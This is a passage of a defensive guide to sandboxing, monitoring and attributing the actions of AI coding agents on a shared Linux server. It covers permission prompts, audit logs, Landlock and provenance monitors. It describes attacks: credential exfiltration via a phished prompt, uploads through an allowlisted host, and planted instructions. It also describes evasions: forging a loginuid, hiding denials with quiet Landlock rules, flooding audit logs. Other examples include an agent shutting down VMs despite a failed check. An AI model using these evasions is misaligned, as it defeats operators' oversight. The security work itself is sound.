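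A process sandbox around the whole harness is a reasonable minimum for A1 while Ana watches the session and the code is her own. If A1 works overnight or builds code from strangers, a virtual machine is better, because in a process sandbox a kernel bug would expose `deploy` and Ben's work as well. The administrator could also store the releases on another machine, so that a break-out on the build server would not by itself give A1 access to them.

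### Boundaries and permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before doing anything beyond reading files. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates do not prove that users were careless. The same article reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

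The experiment probably understates how careful Ana would be, because the testers were not risking their own projects. It also comes from a company promoting the classifier as a replacement for prompts. These caveats explain the decline over a session less easily, and that decline matters for Ana because her sessions are long.

When Anthropic added the process sandbox and let Claude Code work inside it largely without asking, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped. The sandbox improves safety because its limits apply to a command whether or not anyone read it first, and perhaps because people can give more attention to the prompts that remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for OpenAI's Codex. In its illustrative snapshot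 of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 needed review.

People do read some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. It is therefore better for Ana to review a plan, or a short list of exceptions before the session, than to review each command.

Sandboxes can tire users, as approval prompts do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A user who tires of this can turn the sandbox off, or approve prompts that let individual commands run outside it. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's approval. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, if an existing rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt.

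### Credentials sent at the user's own request

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested an attack that deceives the user instead of the model. The researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

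This was one prompt repeated 25 times, so 96% is not a general success rate for such attacks. The usual defences were poorly suited to this one. Defences in the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. A permission prompt would have gone to the same person, whom the researcher had already deceived. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack. Regardless of anyone's intent, a file rule could have made the credentials unreadable, and a network rule could have blocked the outside server.

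Anthropic has since added a category of actions that its classifier should block even when the user requests them, including sending secrets to outside parties. This may stop some attacks of this kind, but a classifier always misses some.

A1's Landlock rules would have stopped the same prompt at the first step, because Ana's credentials are outside the paths they allow. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files, and only the network limit stops commands from sending the credentials out. An administrator who uses it should list those files as forbidden.

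### Harm through a permitted path

An outside party reported a case to Anthropic in which a user's files could be sent to an attacker even though every control on Cowork worked as designed. The network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. A malicious file in the workspace led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted addresses.

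Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as granting access to every function at that destination, including functions nobody had in mind when adding the entry. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token.

A1 has the same weakness. Sandlock can limit it to the vendor's server, but not to Ana's account on that server. OpenShell prevents this by sending model requests to a local address, where software outside the agent's reach adds the vendor's key. NVIDIA warns against also adding the vendor's host to the permitted destinations, because the agent could then connect to it with somebody else's key.

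Rules on the content of requests narrow a grant further. If the administrator turns on inspection for a code-hosting site, OpenShell can let A1 read from the site but block its requests to change anything there. Without inspection, the proxy checks only the host, the port and the program that connects. Microsoft ties each of its placeholders to one tool call, one destination and one operation, and lets the agent use it only once.

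New permissions need as much scrutiny as old ones. Red Hat includes OpenShell in OpenShift AI 3.5 as a Developer Preview, an early version for trying out. Besides the human review described earlier, OpenShell has an optional mode that approves some proposed rules automatically after four checks. The checks reject rules that would let the agent reach certain internal addresses or do more with its credentials. As Red Hat describes them, none of the checks covers a new destination where the agent needs no credentials, and the agent could still send Ana's source code there. Red Hat says any security note also prevents automatic approval, but an administrator should test this before relying on it.

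Permitted actions can do harm without any data leaving. Azure SRE Agent was once instructed to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent had the authority to shut a machine down and did so anyway, because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe. Microsoft now lets the agent read on its own, requires human approval for changes and blocks deletions. Requiring approval for every change brings back the problem of too many prompts, so Microsoft is building a separate guard that evaluates the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Microsoft says this is the least settled part of the design.

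On the build server, A1 could use the publishing service as intended and still publish a broken release. No file or network rule would block this. The service itself can require a passing test run, and it can keep the previous release so that Ana can switch back in a minute.

### What isolation hides from security staff

Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

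The same would happen on the build server. In a process sandbox, A1's commands are ordinary processes, so the host's monitoring records them. With a gVisor container, it mostly records the system calls of gVisor itself, and with a virtual machine, it records the hypervisor's activity. An administrator who moves A1 behind one of these boundaries has to collect events inside it or at its edge. OpenShell produces a stream of security events in a format that common monitoring systems accept, and Microsoft's documentation states that records of tool calls in Azure SRE Agent's sandbox go to the customer's usual monitoring service. An administrator who builds a virtual machine by hand has to set up event collection separately, and should consider that work when choosing a boundary.

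### A test plan for A1

A configuration file is weak evidence that a control works, because several products run with less protection than an administrator might assume. Sandbox documentation from Anthropic and NVIDIA, and Microsoft's page on network settings, describe these defaults:

| Product | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Runs commands unprotected if the sandbox cannot start | `failIfUnavailable` set to true |
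| Claude Code | May retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to false |
| OpenShell | Continues without Landlock if the kernel lacks it | `hard_requirement` |
| OpenShell | Logs web requests that break an inspection rule, then forwards them | `enforcement: enforce` |
| Azure SRE Agent | Unrestricted outbound network mode | Limited or Azure VNet mode |

The administrator should therefore test each rule with one action that must succeed and one that must fail. The plan below assumes that A1 runs under the SELinux policy and the Landlock launcher, the seccomp filter applies to its commands, it publishes through the new service, and it reaches its model only through a proxy that holds the vendor's key.

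| Rule | Must succeed | Must fail | Effect to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 writes only in its project and `/tmp` | Create `probe.txt` in the project | Create `/home/ana/probe.txt` | Only the first file exists |
| A1 cannot read Ana's keys | Print `main.c` | Print a dummy key in `/home/ana/.ssh` | The dummy's text does not appear in A1's output |
| A1 can add releases but not delete them | Publish `test-2` | Delete `test-1` as `deploy` | Both exist, and `test-1` still has all its files |
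| A1's commands have no internet access | Contact the publishing service over its Unix socket | Contact a test server that the administrator runs | The test server's log shows no connection |
| The harness uses only Ana's account with the vendor | Send a request to the model | Send one with a test account's key | The test account shows no use |
| A1 cannot disturb A2 | Stop a process that A1 started | Stop a dummy process in A2's session | The dummy process is still running |

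Testing the actions that must succeed protects Ana's convenience and also helps catch false passes in the tests of forbidden actions. If the server has lost its network connection, every test of a forbidden connection will appear to pass, but the request to the model will also fail, which exposes the problem.

The tests have to run inside A1's boundary. Anthropic notes that commands a person types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. Ana can ask A1 to run a script that the administrator wrote. If the model refuses, the rule remains untested. She should also try the file tests through the harness's file tool, if it has one. Microsoft recently found that its agent could reach a blocked action through a different execution channel, and coding agents have shown the same gap between file tools and the shell.

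Before testing each forbidden action, Ana should confirm that it works from her own shell, on a copy where necessary. Otherwise a mistyped path or an ordinary file permission could cause the expected failure even if the rule isn't working.

An error code alone can be misleading about whether a control worked. If a mistake in the policy protects only one of the 400 files in `test-1`, `rm -r` will delete the other 399 but still report an error and return a failure status. Network errors are also ambiguous. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a program that uses the proxy receives a 403 code when its request is refused, but one that ignores the proxy may report that the network is unreachable or that it cannot find the host, as it might if the connection were broken. The administrator therefore checks the last column of the plan from outside A1's session. The error code is still worth recording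 because it helps show which layer refused the action.

Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, reports tests of an agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform, marking each check as a pass, a fail or a gap and naming what enforces it. A1's plan also needs a gap mark. Ana wants nothing from `customers.csv` to reach the model vendor, but A1 is allowed to read the whole project and can send whatever it reads to the vendor in a request. No test of this requirement can pass until she moves the file out of A1's reach or replaces it with invented records.

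Wiggers also quotes a practitioner's suggestion to withdraw an agent's access while one of its tool calls is still pending and check that no unauthorised effect follows. On the build server, Ana could start a delayed write from A1, end the session, and see whether the file appears. If it does, a background process kept running after the session ended.

Like ContractWarden's property tests, these checks cover known rules and don't include anyone trying to bypass those rules. They are easy enough to repeat, though, and should run again after every update to the kernel, the SELinux policy, the launcher or the harness. Claude Code shows why harness updates matter. Before version 2.1.285, a setting in a project's files could re-enable the retry outside the sandbox after a user had disabled it. Before version 2.1.284, its proxy would connect to an allowed host name even if the name resolved to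 an address on the user's own machine.

The administrator can set the plan to run automatically when the server starts, before any agent starts. If a forbidden action succeeds, no agent should start until someone has found the cause. If a permitted action fails, Ana can't use that tool for the morning, and the fix should be to add a narrow rule rather than run a session without the sandbox.

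## Recording which agent did what on one machine

The test plan shows whether a control works, but not whose agent it blocked or whose agent deleted release 41 at 14:03. The kernel doesn't track agent sessions, but it keeps several numbers and labels on every process, and most of them stay the same when A1 switches to `deploy`. If one of these has a value unique to A1, and a log stores that value with each action, an investigator can trace the `rm` command to A1.

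### Markers that tie a process to a session

| Marker | After `sudo -u deploy` | What it separates on the build server |
|---|---|---|
| Effective user number | Changes to that of `deploy` | Nothing, once all three agents use `deploy` |
| Login UID | Stays | Ana's processes from Ben's |
| Audit session number | Stays | One login from another |
| Process ancestry | Stays | A1 from A2, if a log captured it in time |
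| Control group | Stays | A1 from A2, if a launcher gave each its own |
| Process namespace | Stays | A1 from A2, if each has its own container |
| SELinux context | Stays, unless a rule changes it | A1 from A2, if their categories differ |

Process ancestry is the chain of parent processes from a command such as `rm` back to the agent's harness. It is unreliable evidence because Linux reuses process IDs, and a process whose parent exits gets a new parent, usually `systemd`, the program that starts all the others.

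A control group is a set of processes that the kernel counts and limits together, and `systemd` creates one for each service. A process namespace gives a container its own numbering of processes, and a process cannot move from it to the namespace outside. Linux audit, the kernel's standard logging system, records neither. It predates containers and records nothing about them, as Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) note in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*. To log control groups and process namespaces, an administrator needs another tool, such as an eBPF program.

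Audit records include the SELinux context, so the categories c101 and c102 would distinguish A1 from A2 in the log even if they never blocked any access.

A child process inherits its markers from its parent, but A1 can avoid passing on its own markers by having a running program start the process instead. For example, if A1 adds a job to Ana's crontab, the cron service starts it later. The job descends from cron and has a new audit session number. It still has Ana's login UID, but only because cron sets one for each job.

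### The login UID and its gaps

When Ana logs in over SSH, the login program calls a module named `pam_loginuid`, which records her user number as the new process's login UID. Audit records show it as `auid`. All the processes she starts inherit it, and `sudo` doesn't change it. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* warns administrators not to add the module to `sudo` or `su`, because the login UID would change to that of the account the user switched to.

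The kernel assigns the audit session number, `ses`, at the same moment. If Ana logs in twice and starts one agent from each login, A1 and A2 have the same login UID but different session numbers.

The login UID cannot distinguish Ana from her agents. If the audit record for a deletion has her UID in `auid`, that rules out Ben and B1, but Ana, A1 or A2 could have run the command.

Services that start at boot have no login UID, since nobody logged in to start them. Their `auid` and `ses` fields both contain 4294967295, which is −1 stored as an unsigned 32-bit number. Red Hat's *What does "auid=4294967295" mean in the RHEL audit log?* includes such a record from cron. If the administrator ran all three agents as ordinary boot services under `deploy`, these fields would not even distinguish Ana's agents from Ben's.

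The publishing service that A1 contacts over a Unix socket starts at boot and adds releases for any program that connects, so audit records of its work also have no login UID. The service can get the connecting program's process number from the kernel, use it to look up the program's audit session number, and log that session number with each release.

An agent can also forge its login UID if none has been set. According to Linux kernel documentation's *procfs audit loginuid*, a process needs no permission to set the value while it is unset. An agent in a boot service could write Ben's user number into its own `/proc/self/loginuid`, and later audit records would attribute its actions to Ben. The kernel logs the change in a LOGIN record, which reveals the forgery. The record contains the agent's own user number instead of the `uid=0` of a real login, because login programs run as root. Once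 the login UID is set, only a process with the `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` capability can change it, and the administrator can make it immutable.

Direct logins to a shared account cause a similar loss. Grubb (2013), in *why auid always unset?*, advises forbidding direct root logins because administrators share that account. If Ana and Ben logged in as `deploy` instead of switching to it, `auid` would contain only `deploy`'s user ID.

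### The 14:03 deletion with and without a wrapper

Linux audit doesn't log successful deletions unless a rule tells it to. To have a record of the 14:03 deletion, the administrator must have added a rule like this one beforehand:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/releases \
  -F perm=wa -F key=releases
```

It logs every change that a 64-bit program makes under `/srv/releases`. Another rule with `arch=b32` covers 32-bit programs.

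The administrator also needs a wrapper, a small program that starts each agent session with markers of its own. On a server with `systemd`, it can be a script that Ana may run as root and that accepts only the session's name from her. For A1 it runs this command:

```
systemd-run --pty --same-dir --uid=ana --unit=agent-A1 \
  -p PAMName=agent /usr/local/bin/agent
```

`systemd` starts the harness as a new service with its own control group. `PAMName=agent` refers to a login configuration, written by the administrator, that includes `pam_loginuid`. The harness therefore gets Ana's login UID and a new audit session number, as if she had logged in again just for A1. This wrapper doesn't restrict A1, which can still use `sudo`.

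Suppose A1 deletes release 41 and, two seconds later, A2 deletes release 38, an old one. Ana's user number is 1001 and that of `deploy` is 990. These invented records are shortened, and each deletion shows only the last of its many calls, which removes the emptied directory:

```
09:12:40 LOGIN    pid=4101 uid=0 old-auid=4294967295 auid=1001 ses=71
09:15:05 LOGIN    pid=4166 uid=0 old-auid=4294967295 auid=1001 ses=72
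14:03:07 SYSCALL  syscall=263 success=yes ppid=5210 pid=5211
                  auid=1001 uid=990 ses=71 comm="rm" key="releases"
         PATH     name="/srv/releases/41" nametype=DELETE
14:03:09 SYSCALL  syscall=263 success=yes ppid=5216 pid=5217
                  auid=1001 uid=990 ses=72 comm="rm" key="releases"
         PATH     name="/srv/releases/38" nametype=DELETE
```

Both deletions have `uid=990`, so the account alone doesn't show which agent made each one. The deletion of release 41 has session number 71, which matches the login at 09:12:40. The `systemd` journal stores a service's name and audit session number with each message the service writes. It lists session 71 under `agent-A1`, so A1 deleted release 41.

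Without the wrapper, Ana logs in once and starts both harnesses from that login, in two terminal windows:

```
09:10:02 LOGIN    pid=3990 uid=0 old-auid=4294967295 auid=1001 ses=66
14:03:07 SYSCALL  syscall=263 success=yes ppid=5210 pid=5211
                  auid=1001 uid=990 ses=66 comm="rm" key="releases"
         PATH     name="/srv/releases/41" nametype=DELETE
14:03:09 SYSCALL  syscall=263 success=yes ppid=5216 pid=5217
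                  auid=1001 uid=990 ses=66 comm="rm" key="releases"
         PATH     name="/srv/releases/38" nametype=DELETE
```

The deletions now differ only in their times, releases and process numbers. The parents, 5210 and 5216, were `sudo` processes that exited as soon as `rm` finished, and nothing in this log connects them to either harness. The records would be the same if Ana had typed the commands herself.

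The administrator can recover some of this by also logging every program that Ana's processes execute. An investigator could then follow the parent numbers from `rm` through `sudo` and the shell to one of the two harness processes. The chain breaks if a process in it never executed a program of its own, or if a parent exited early. The investigator would also need to know which harness process was A1. The harness's logs might show this if only one session's log contains the command, but A1 runs as `ana` and can probably edit any log that the harness keeps in Ana's files.

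### Landlock's records of refused actions

Landlock can send a record to Linux audit when it refuses an action. Suppose A1 runs under the Landlock launcher, the wrapper starts that launcher, and A1 tries to print Ana's SSH key. The shortened records could look like this:

```
LANDLOCK_ACCESS  domain=1b07c52e4 blockers=fs.read_file
                 path="/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa"
LANDLOCK_DOMAIN  domain=1b07c52e4 status=allocated mode=enforcing
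                 pid=4101 uid=1001 exe="/usr/local/bin/agent-launch"
SYSCALL          syscall=257 success=no exit=-13 ppid=5301 pid=5302
                 auid=1001 uid=1001 ses=71 comm="cat"
```

The LANDLOCK_ACCESS record contains the number of the domain that refused the action, the missing right and the file. The LANDLOCK_DOMAIN record describes the process as it was when it created the domain. That process was the launcher, which then replaced itself with the harness and kept the process number 4101. The domain number therefore leads to A1's harness even if `cat` and its parents have exited.

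As Salaün explains, the kernel describes a domain's creator only once, with the first denial it logs for that domain. An investigator who starts from a later denial has to search back through the log for the domain number, which the kernel never reuses before a restart. The administrator should therefore keep the log for at least as long as the longest agent session. When the kernel frees the domain, it records the total number of denials, including those it didn't log individually.

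With Landlock's default settings, the log would contain none of these records for A1. Landlock logs denials for the program that restricted itself, but it stops once that program executes another. Salaün reasons that developers can predict what their own program will do, but not necessarily what other programs will do. A1's launcher executes the harness immediately after restricting itself, so all of A1's work happens after logging has stopped. To have A1's denials logged, the launcher must pass the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` when it calls `landlock_restrict_self`. The flag requires Landlock version 7.

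Linux man-pages' *landlock_restrict_self(2)* recommends this flag only if every program in the domain should comply with the rules, because the log may otherwise fill with unimportant entries. A coding agent will certainly produce some of those, but it is still better to log its denials because they are the main record of what A1 tried and failed to do. From version 10, the launcher can mark particular files as quiet to keep expected denials out of the log.

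A1 can misuse quiet rules to hide an attempt to read the key in `.ssh`. It can add an inner Landlock layer that also denies access to that directory and marks it as quiet. Landlock attributes a refusal to the innermost layer that denied the access, so it would not log this one. The key stays safe, but the administrator doesn't learn of the attempt.

*Landlock Trace Events* (Salaün, 2026) describes a separate output in newer kernels that A1 cannot silence this way. The kernel emits an event when a process creates a domain, so a monitor can record A1's domain number at the start instead of waiting for a denial. It also emits an event for each denial, regardless of the logging flags. In Salaün's example, Landlock stops `cat` from reading `/etc/passwd`, and the event contains `logged=0`, meaning that audit would not have logged it. Reading these events requires administrative privileges because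 they cover every sandboxed process on the machine.

### One traced container per session

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided having to sort events by session. They ran each agent session in a new Docker container and attached a separate copy of `strace`, a tool that logs system calls, to the container's first process. Each copy follows all of that process's descendants, which stay inside the container, and writes its own log, so every event in a log comes from the same session.

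To check this, they ran three sessions at once in each of ten trials. The sessions ran scripts instead of agents, and each script put a unique tag in its commands, file names and output. The 30 logs contained 8,240 events from 450 processes. The session's own tag appeared in 720 lines, and no line contained another session's tag. A separate monitor that read each process's control group 20 times a second also found every process in the right container.

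The result confirms that the arrangement works when nothing interferes with it. A malicious agent might use `ptrace` to disrupt the tracer, but King and colleagues leave that case for later work. They also leave open how to tell which tool call within a session caused an event.

Their guarantee excludes three kinds of deployment:

- agents that run as ordinary processes on a shared machine, without a wrapper
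- long-running agent services that started before the tracing did
- agents built into code editors or desktop applications

A1 and A2 are in the excluded group when Ana starts them from her own shell. King and colleagues say the guarantee also covers other launchers that keep a session's processes in one bounded tree, such as a `systemd` service with a private process namespace. The wrapper above has no private process namespace, so its separation depends on the inherited markers.

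The same researchers used this method to build ACE, a collection of 4,047 recorded agent sessions, some of which contain attacks. They tested how well ten detectors found the attacks using kernel evidence (the `strace` log), application evidence (the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript), or both. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random session with a successful attack as more suspicious than a random session without one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

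All ten detectors did best with both application and kernel evidence when their training data included the kinds of attack they were tested on, and seven still did when it didn't. For instance, a detector built from decision trees scored 0.703 with application evidence, 0.750 with kernel evidence and 0.850 with both. The highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a fine-tuned language model that used kernel evidence alone.

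The value of each source depends on the attack. These are averages over the ten detectors for familiar kinds of attack:

| Attack | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| A retrieved document contains planted instructions | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| An agent runs an injected shell command | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| A planted text changes which option the agent prefers | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

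Secret copying never appears in the transcript, while planted instructions may change only the agent's text and leave no unusual system calls.

The scores may favour kernel evidence, because a session counted as an attack only if the recorded evidence showed the attack's effect, and in 1,119 of the 1,358 attacked sessions that effect appeared only in system calls. When King and colleagues scored only the other 239, most of the detectors they checked on unfamiliar attacks still did better with kernel evidence than with application evidence, so the labelling doesn't explain the whole difference.

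Detecting an attack and attributing it are separate tasks, but an investigator needs both the kernel's record and the transcript for each. For the 14:03 deletion, the kernel's record shows that A1's session deleted the release, and the transcript shows whether Ana had asked for the deletion.

### Influence that passes through a file

Session markers identify the process that carried out an action, which may not be the one that caused it. Suppose A1 adds a line to a clean-up script in a shared directory, and B1 later runs the script. The audit log correctly records B1's session and Ben's login UID, but the investigator also needs to know that A1 wrote the line. A history of how processes and files influenced each other, which researchers call provenance, can show this.

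Agent-Warden, the monitor by Cui and colleagues, marks each process and file that an agent has influenced. The mark spreads through child processes, writes and reads, as ContractWarden's labels do. A marked process also passes its mark to its parent when it exits.

In a test of influence through a file, Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two ways of storing the marks on two types of processor. All the runs used the same prepared chain, so they show that the result is repeatable but don't measure how many real chains the monitor would catch. Agent-Warden slowed a demanding artificial workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't detect memory-mapped file access or io_uring requests, and it doesn't yet follow pipes or Unix sockets.

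The mark is a single bit, so it shows only that some monitored agent was involved. To distinguish A1 from A2, an investigator has to follow the logged links back to a harness. In ContractWarden, the label is enough to tell them apart because tasks are numbered.

Agent-Warden's exit rule can also spread the mark too far. If a background process has lost its original parent, it may pass its mark to `systemd` when it exits, and every service that `systemd` starts afterwards would inherit the mark. Agent-Warden keeps the marks on files in memory, so they are lost when the machine restarts or when the kernel removes a file's entry from its cache.

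*AgentLoupe* describes a monitor that links actions to individual prompts. It hooks into the harness's encryption library to read messages to and from the model in plain text, and assigns a new number to each independent prompt. The number passes to child processes, to files they write, to programs that open or execute those files, and across network connections. If a process already has a number when a new prompt arrives, the monitor records a link from the new number to the old one instead of merging the two histories.

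In one of AgentLoupe's two case studies, an agent installed a malicious script and an hourly cron job. Cron later ran the script, which opened a connection that gave an attacker a shell. AgentLoupe traced this connection to the model interaction that had produced the script. In the other case study, one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, and a later session followed it after an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

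AgentSight, the earlier monitor by Zheng and colleagues, would miss both links. It watches the agent's own process tree and matches prompts to actions by their timing and text, but cron runs outside that tree, and hours can pass between the prompt and the action.

In three tasks with Claude Code, AgentLoupe increased completion times by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. Nobody has yet measured how often AgentLoupe creates a false link or misses a real one, so its links are good leads for an investigation but weak grounds for blaming Ana. The prompt number doesn't identify her, so the investigator still needs the login UID or the wrapper's record. AgentLoupe's logs also contain the text of her conversations with the model, so the administrator should restrict who can read them.

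### The cost of monitoring and lost events

A missing record doesn't prove that an action never happened, because monitors can lose events under load. Houssel and colleagues tested several systems that record provenance, using 50,000 network connections, 50,000 file creations and 50,000 program starts. They compared the known number of operations with the number in each system's output:

| System | How it collects events | Events lost | Added processor time |
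|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | eBPF | None | 5.9% network, 12% files |
| SPADE | Linux audit | 91–99% | 13.4% program starts |
| CamFlow | Modified kernel | 95–96% in two tests, none in one | 55% network, 45% files |

These bursts were far heavier than A1's usual work, and the systems ran with their default settings. The comparison also doesn't show whether SPADE's events were lost in Linux audit or in SPADE itself. eAudit had an easier task because it writes a plain stream of events and leaves other software to build the provenance graph.

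Even so, a large build can produce a burst of records, and A1 could deliberately create one before deleting something. The administrator should log only what an investigation would need, such as changes to `/srv/releases`, program starts under Ana's and Ben's login UIDs, and Landlock denials. The command `auditctl -s` prints how many records Linux audit has lost since the machine started, and any increase should raise an alert.

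A monitor that reads a file name when a system call begins can also record the wrong name, because it is open to the same race as a seccomp supervisor. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one address in the program's memory as an argument. They favour eBPF programs attached to the Linux Security Modules hooks, which run after the kernel has copied the arguments.

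Such a program can also monitor a single control group. In the test of program starts, with one container to monitor and another to ignore, monitoring only the one group added 0.45% to processor time. Checking the control group inside the eBPF program added 0.85%, and recording everything to filter it later added 1.66%. The wrapper already gives A1 its own control group, so a monitor for A1 can use the first method, which adds the least processor time, and avoid running on events from Ben's programs.

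## Attributing actions when several parties share a credential

Session numbers and control groups can link the `rm` command to A1 if A1's own processes run it. If A1 logs in with a key or sends a token to a service, another program does the work, and the log may record only the credential's account. When several people and agents share the credential, that account doesn't show which of them acted.

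Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework funded by Australia's industry department, separate finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the person or organisation answerable for that agent. They describe three ways in which an investigator can identify the agent and still not find its owner:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent uses an account that several people share or that belongs to nobody in particular. `deploy` is such an account.
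- **Agents with several users.** An agent works for several people, but nobody records who requested each task. If Ana and Ben both sent requests to one release agent through a team chat, its log might contain the deletion but not which of them asked for it.
- **Missing links to owners.** The agent has an identity of its own, but the company's identity system doesn't connect it to anyone. An administrator might have created an account called `agent-7` in the spring without writing down whose agent would use it.

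On the build server, a shared credential can hide the agent as well as its owner.

### What a shared key proves

Many services accept a bearer token or an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who presents it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency NIST, warns that such strings do not prove identity. A log entry with the token's number proves only that someone had a copy.

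An SSH key gives slightly better evidence. The client uses the private key to sign a message that the server can check, so the key itself never crosses the network. A successful login therefore proves that the client could use the private key at that moment. Someone who had only read the server's logs could not have logged in. The login doesn't show which of the key's holders was responsible, and the client may not even have had the key file, since it could have signed through `ssh-agent`.

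Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) gives tokens similar protection by requiring the client to sign each request with a private key tied to the token. NIST recommends DPoP as a defense against token theft. However, if A1 and A2 can both read that private key, either can sign requests, and the service cannot tell which one did.

An investigator also can't assume the list of credential holders is complete. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where any program that can read the file can copy them.

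### The 14:03 deletion as an investigation

Suppose that the team publishes by logging in to `deploy` with one SSH key instead of using `sudo`. Ana and Ben each keep a copy in their home directories, where their agents can read it, and a clean-up job on another server has a third copy. The administrator starts each agent through the wrapper and logs changes to releases and the programs that Ana's and Ben's processes execute. After release 41 disappears, the logs contain these invented and shortened records:

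```
14:02:51 sshd[6120]  Accepted publickey for deploy from 127.0.0.1
                     port 51544 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:3kQv...
14:02:51 LOGIN       pid=6120 uid=0 old-auid=4294967295 auid=990 ses=80
14:03:07 SYSCALL     syscall=263 success=yes ppid=6131 pid=6132
                     auid=990 uid=990 ses=80 comm="rm" key="releases"
```

Session number 80 links the deletion to a login, and process number 6120 links that login to a network connection. Both user numbers belong to `deploy`. The text after `SHA256:` is the key's fingerprint, which is the same for every copy. The investigator therefore starts with everyone who could have used the key and looks for evidence that rules people out:

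| Evidence | Candidates left | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Known access to the key | Ana, A1, A2, Ben, B1, the administrator, the clean-up job | Somebody else may have a copy |
| The connection came from the build server itself | All except the clean-up job | A connection forwarded through the server also has this address |
| Only Ana, A1 and A2 had live sessions at 14:02:51 | Ana, A1, A2 | A background process can outlive its session |
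| A1 and A2 each started `ssh` at 14:02:50, and Ana's shell started nothing | A1, A2 | A program can log in through a library without starting `ssh` |

Process ancestry is less useful here than after `sudo`, because the ancestry of `rm` leads back to the SSH server, which started the shell for `deploy`, not to either harness. The investigator has to trace the ancestry of the two `ssh` clients instead. Their audit session numbers, 71 and 72, identify them as belonging to A1 and A2.

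Agents A1 and A2 both logged in as `deploy` within the same second, using the same key from the same address. The log contains one login from port 51544 and another from port 51560, but the execution records don't include the client's port, so the investigator can't use them to match each login to an agent. Running `ss -tnp` as root while the connections were open would have listed the process behind each port. After the connections close, the investigator needs a monitor that saved this information at the time. Matching the records by their order would be a guess, since the client that starts first doesn't always connect first.

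Both agents are Ana's, so the investigator has still identified the owner. If the last two candidates had been A1 and B1, the same evidence would have identified neither the agent nor the owner. A team that can't give every agent its own key should at least give each person a different one. The key's fingerprint would then distinguish Ana's agents from Ben's, assuming neither person had copied the other's key.

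A unique identifier on each token could have shown directly which session received the token used for the deletion. If the login server had issued token 118 to A1 and token 119 to A2, and the deletion log contained 118, the investigator would have started with A1. But A2 could also have used token 118 if it could read A1's files.

### Why access does not show who gave the instruction

Suppose a saved port number shows that A1 made the connection. Ana may have asked it to delete release 41, A1 may have misunderstood a request for disk space, or it may have followed an instruction that a stranger planted in a README. The access records would be the same in each case, so the investigator again needs the sources of the text that A1 read and the session's transcript, preferably a copy that A1 could not edit.

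A request entered in Ana's session is good evidence that she gave the instruction, but she may not have written it. In Anthropic's phishing test, the employee pasted a prompt that someone else had written. Both the credentials and the transcript would have led to the employee.

Several agents can also contribute to one deletion. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there is no decisive step. In the third case, A2 might list release 41 as unused because no test refers to it, B1 might tidy the list into a file called `safe-to-delete.txt`, and A1 might delete everything in that file when Ana asks for space. Better logging would show all three steps, but no single step would be the cause. Reid and colleagues conclude that such an outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents together.

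### Separate accounts and session credentials

The simplest preventive measure is to give each agent its own system account, such as `ana-a1`, `ana-a2` and `ben-b1`. The wrapper can start each harness under its own account, and ordinary file permissions then stop A2 from reading A1's tokens. Even a log that stores only the effective user ID will distinguish the agents, unless they all switch to `deploy` again. They should instead publish through a service that records the calling account.

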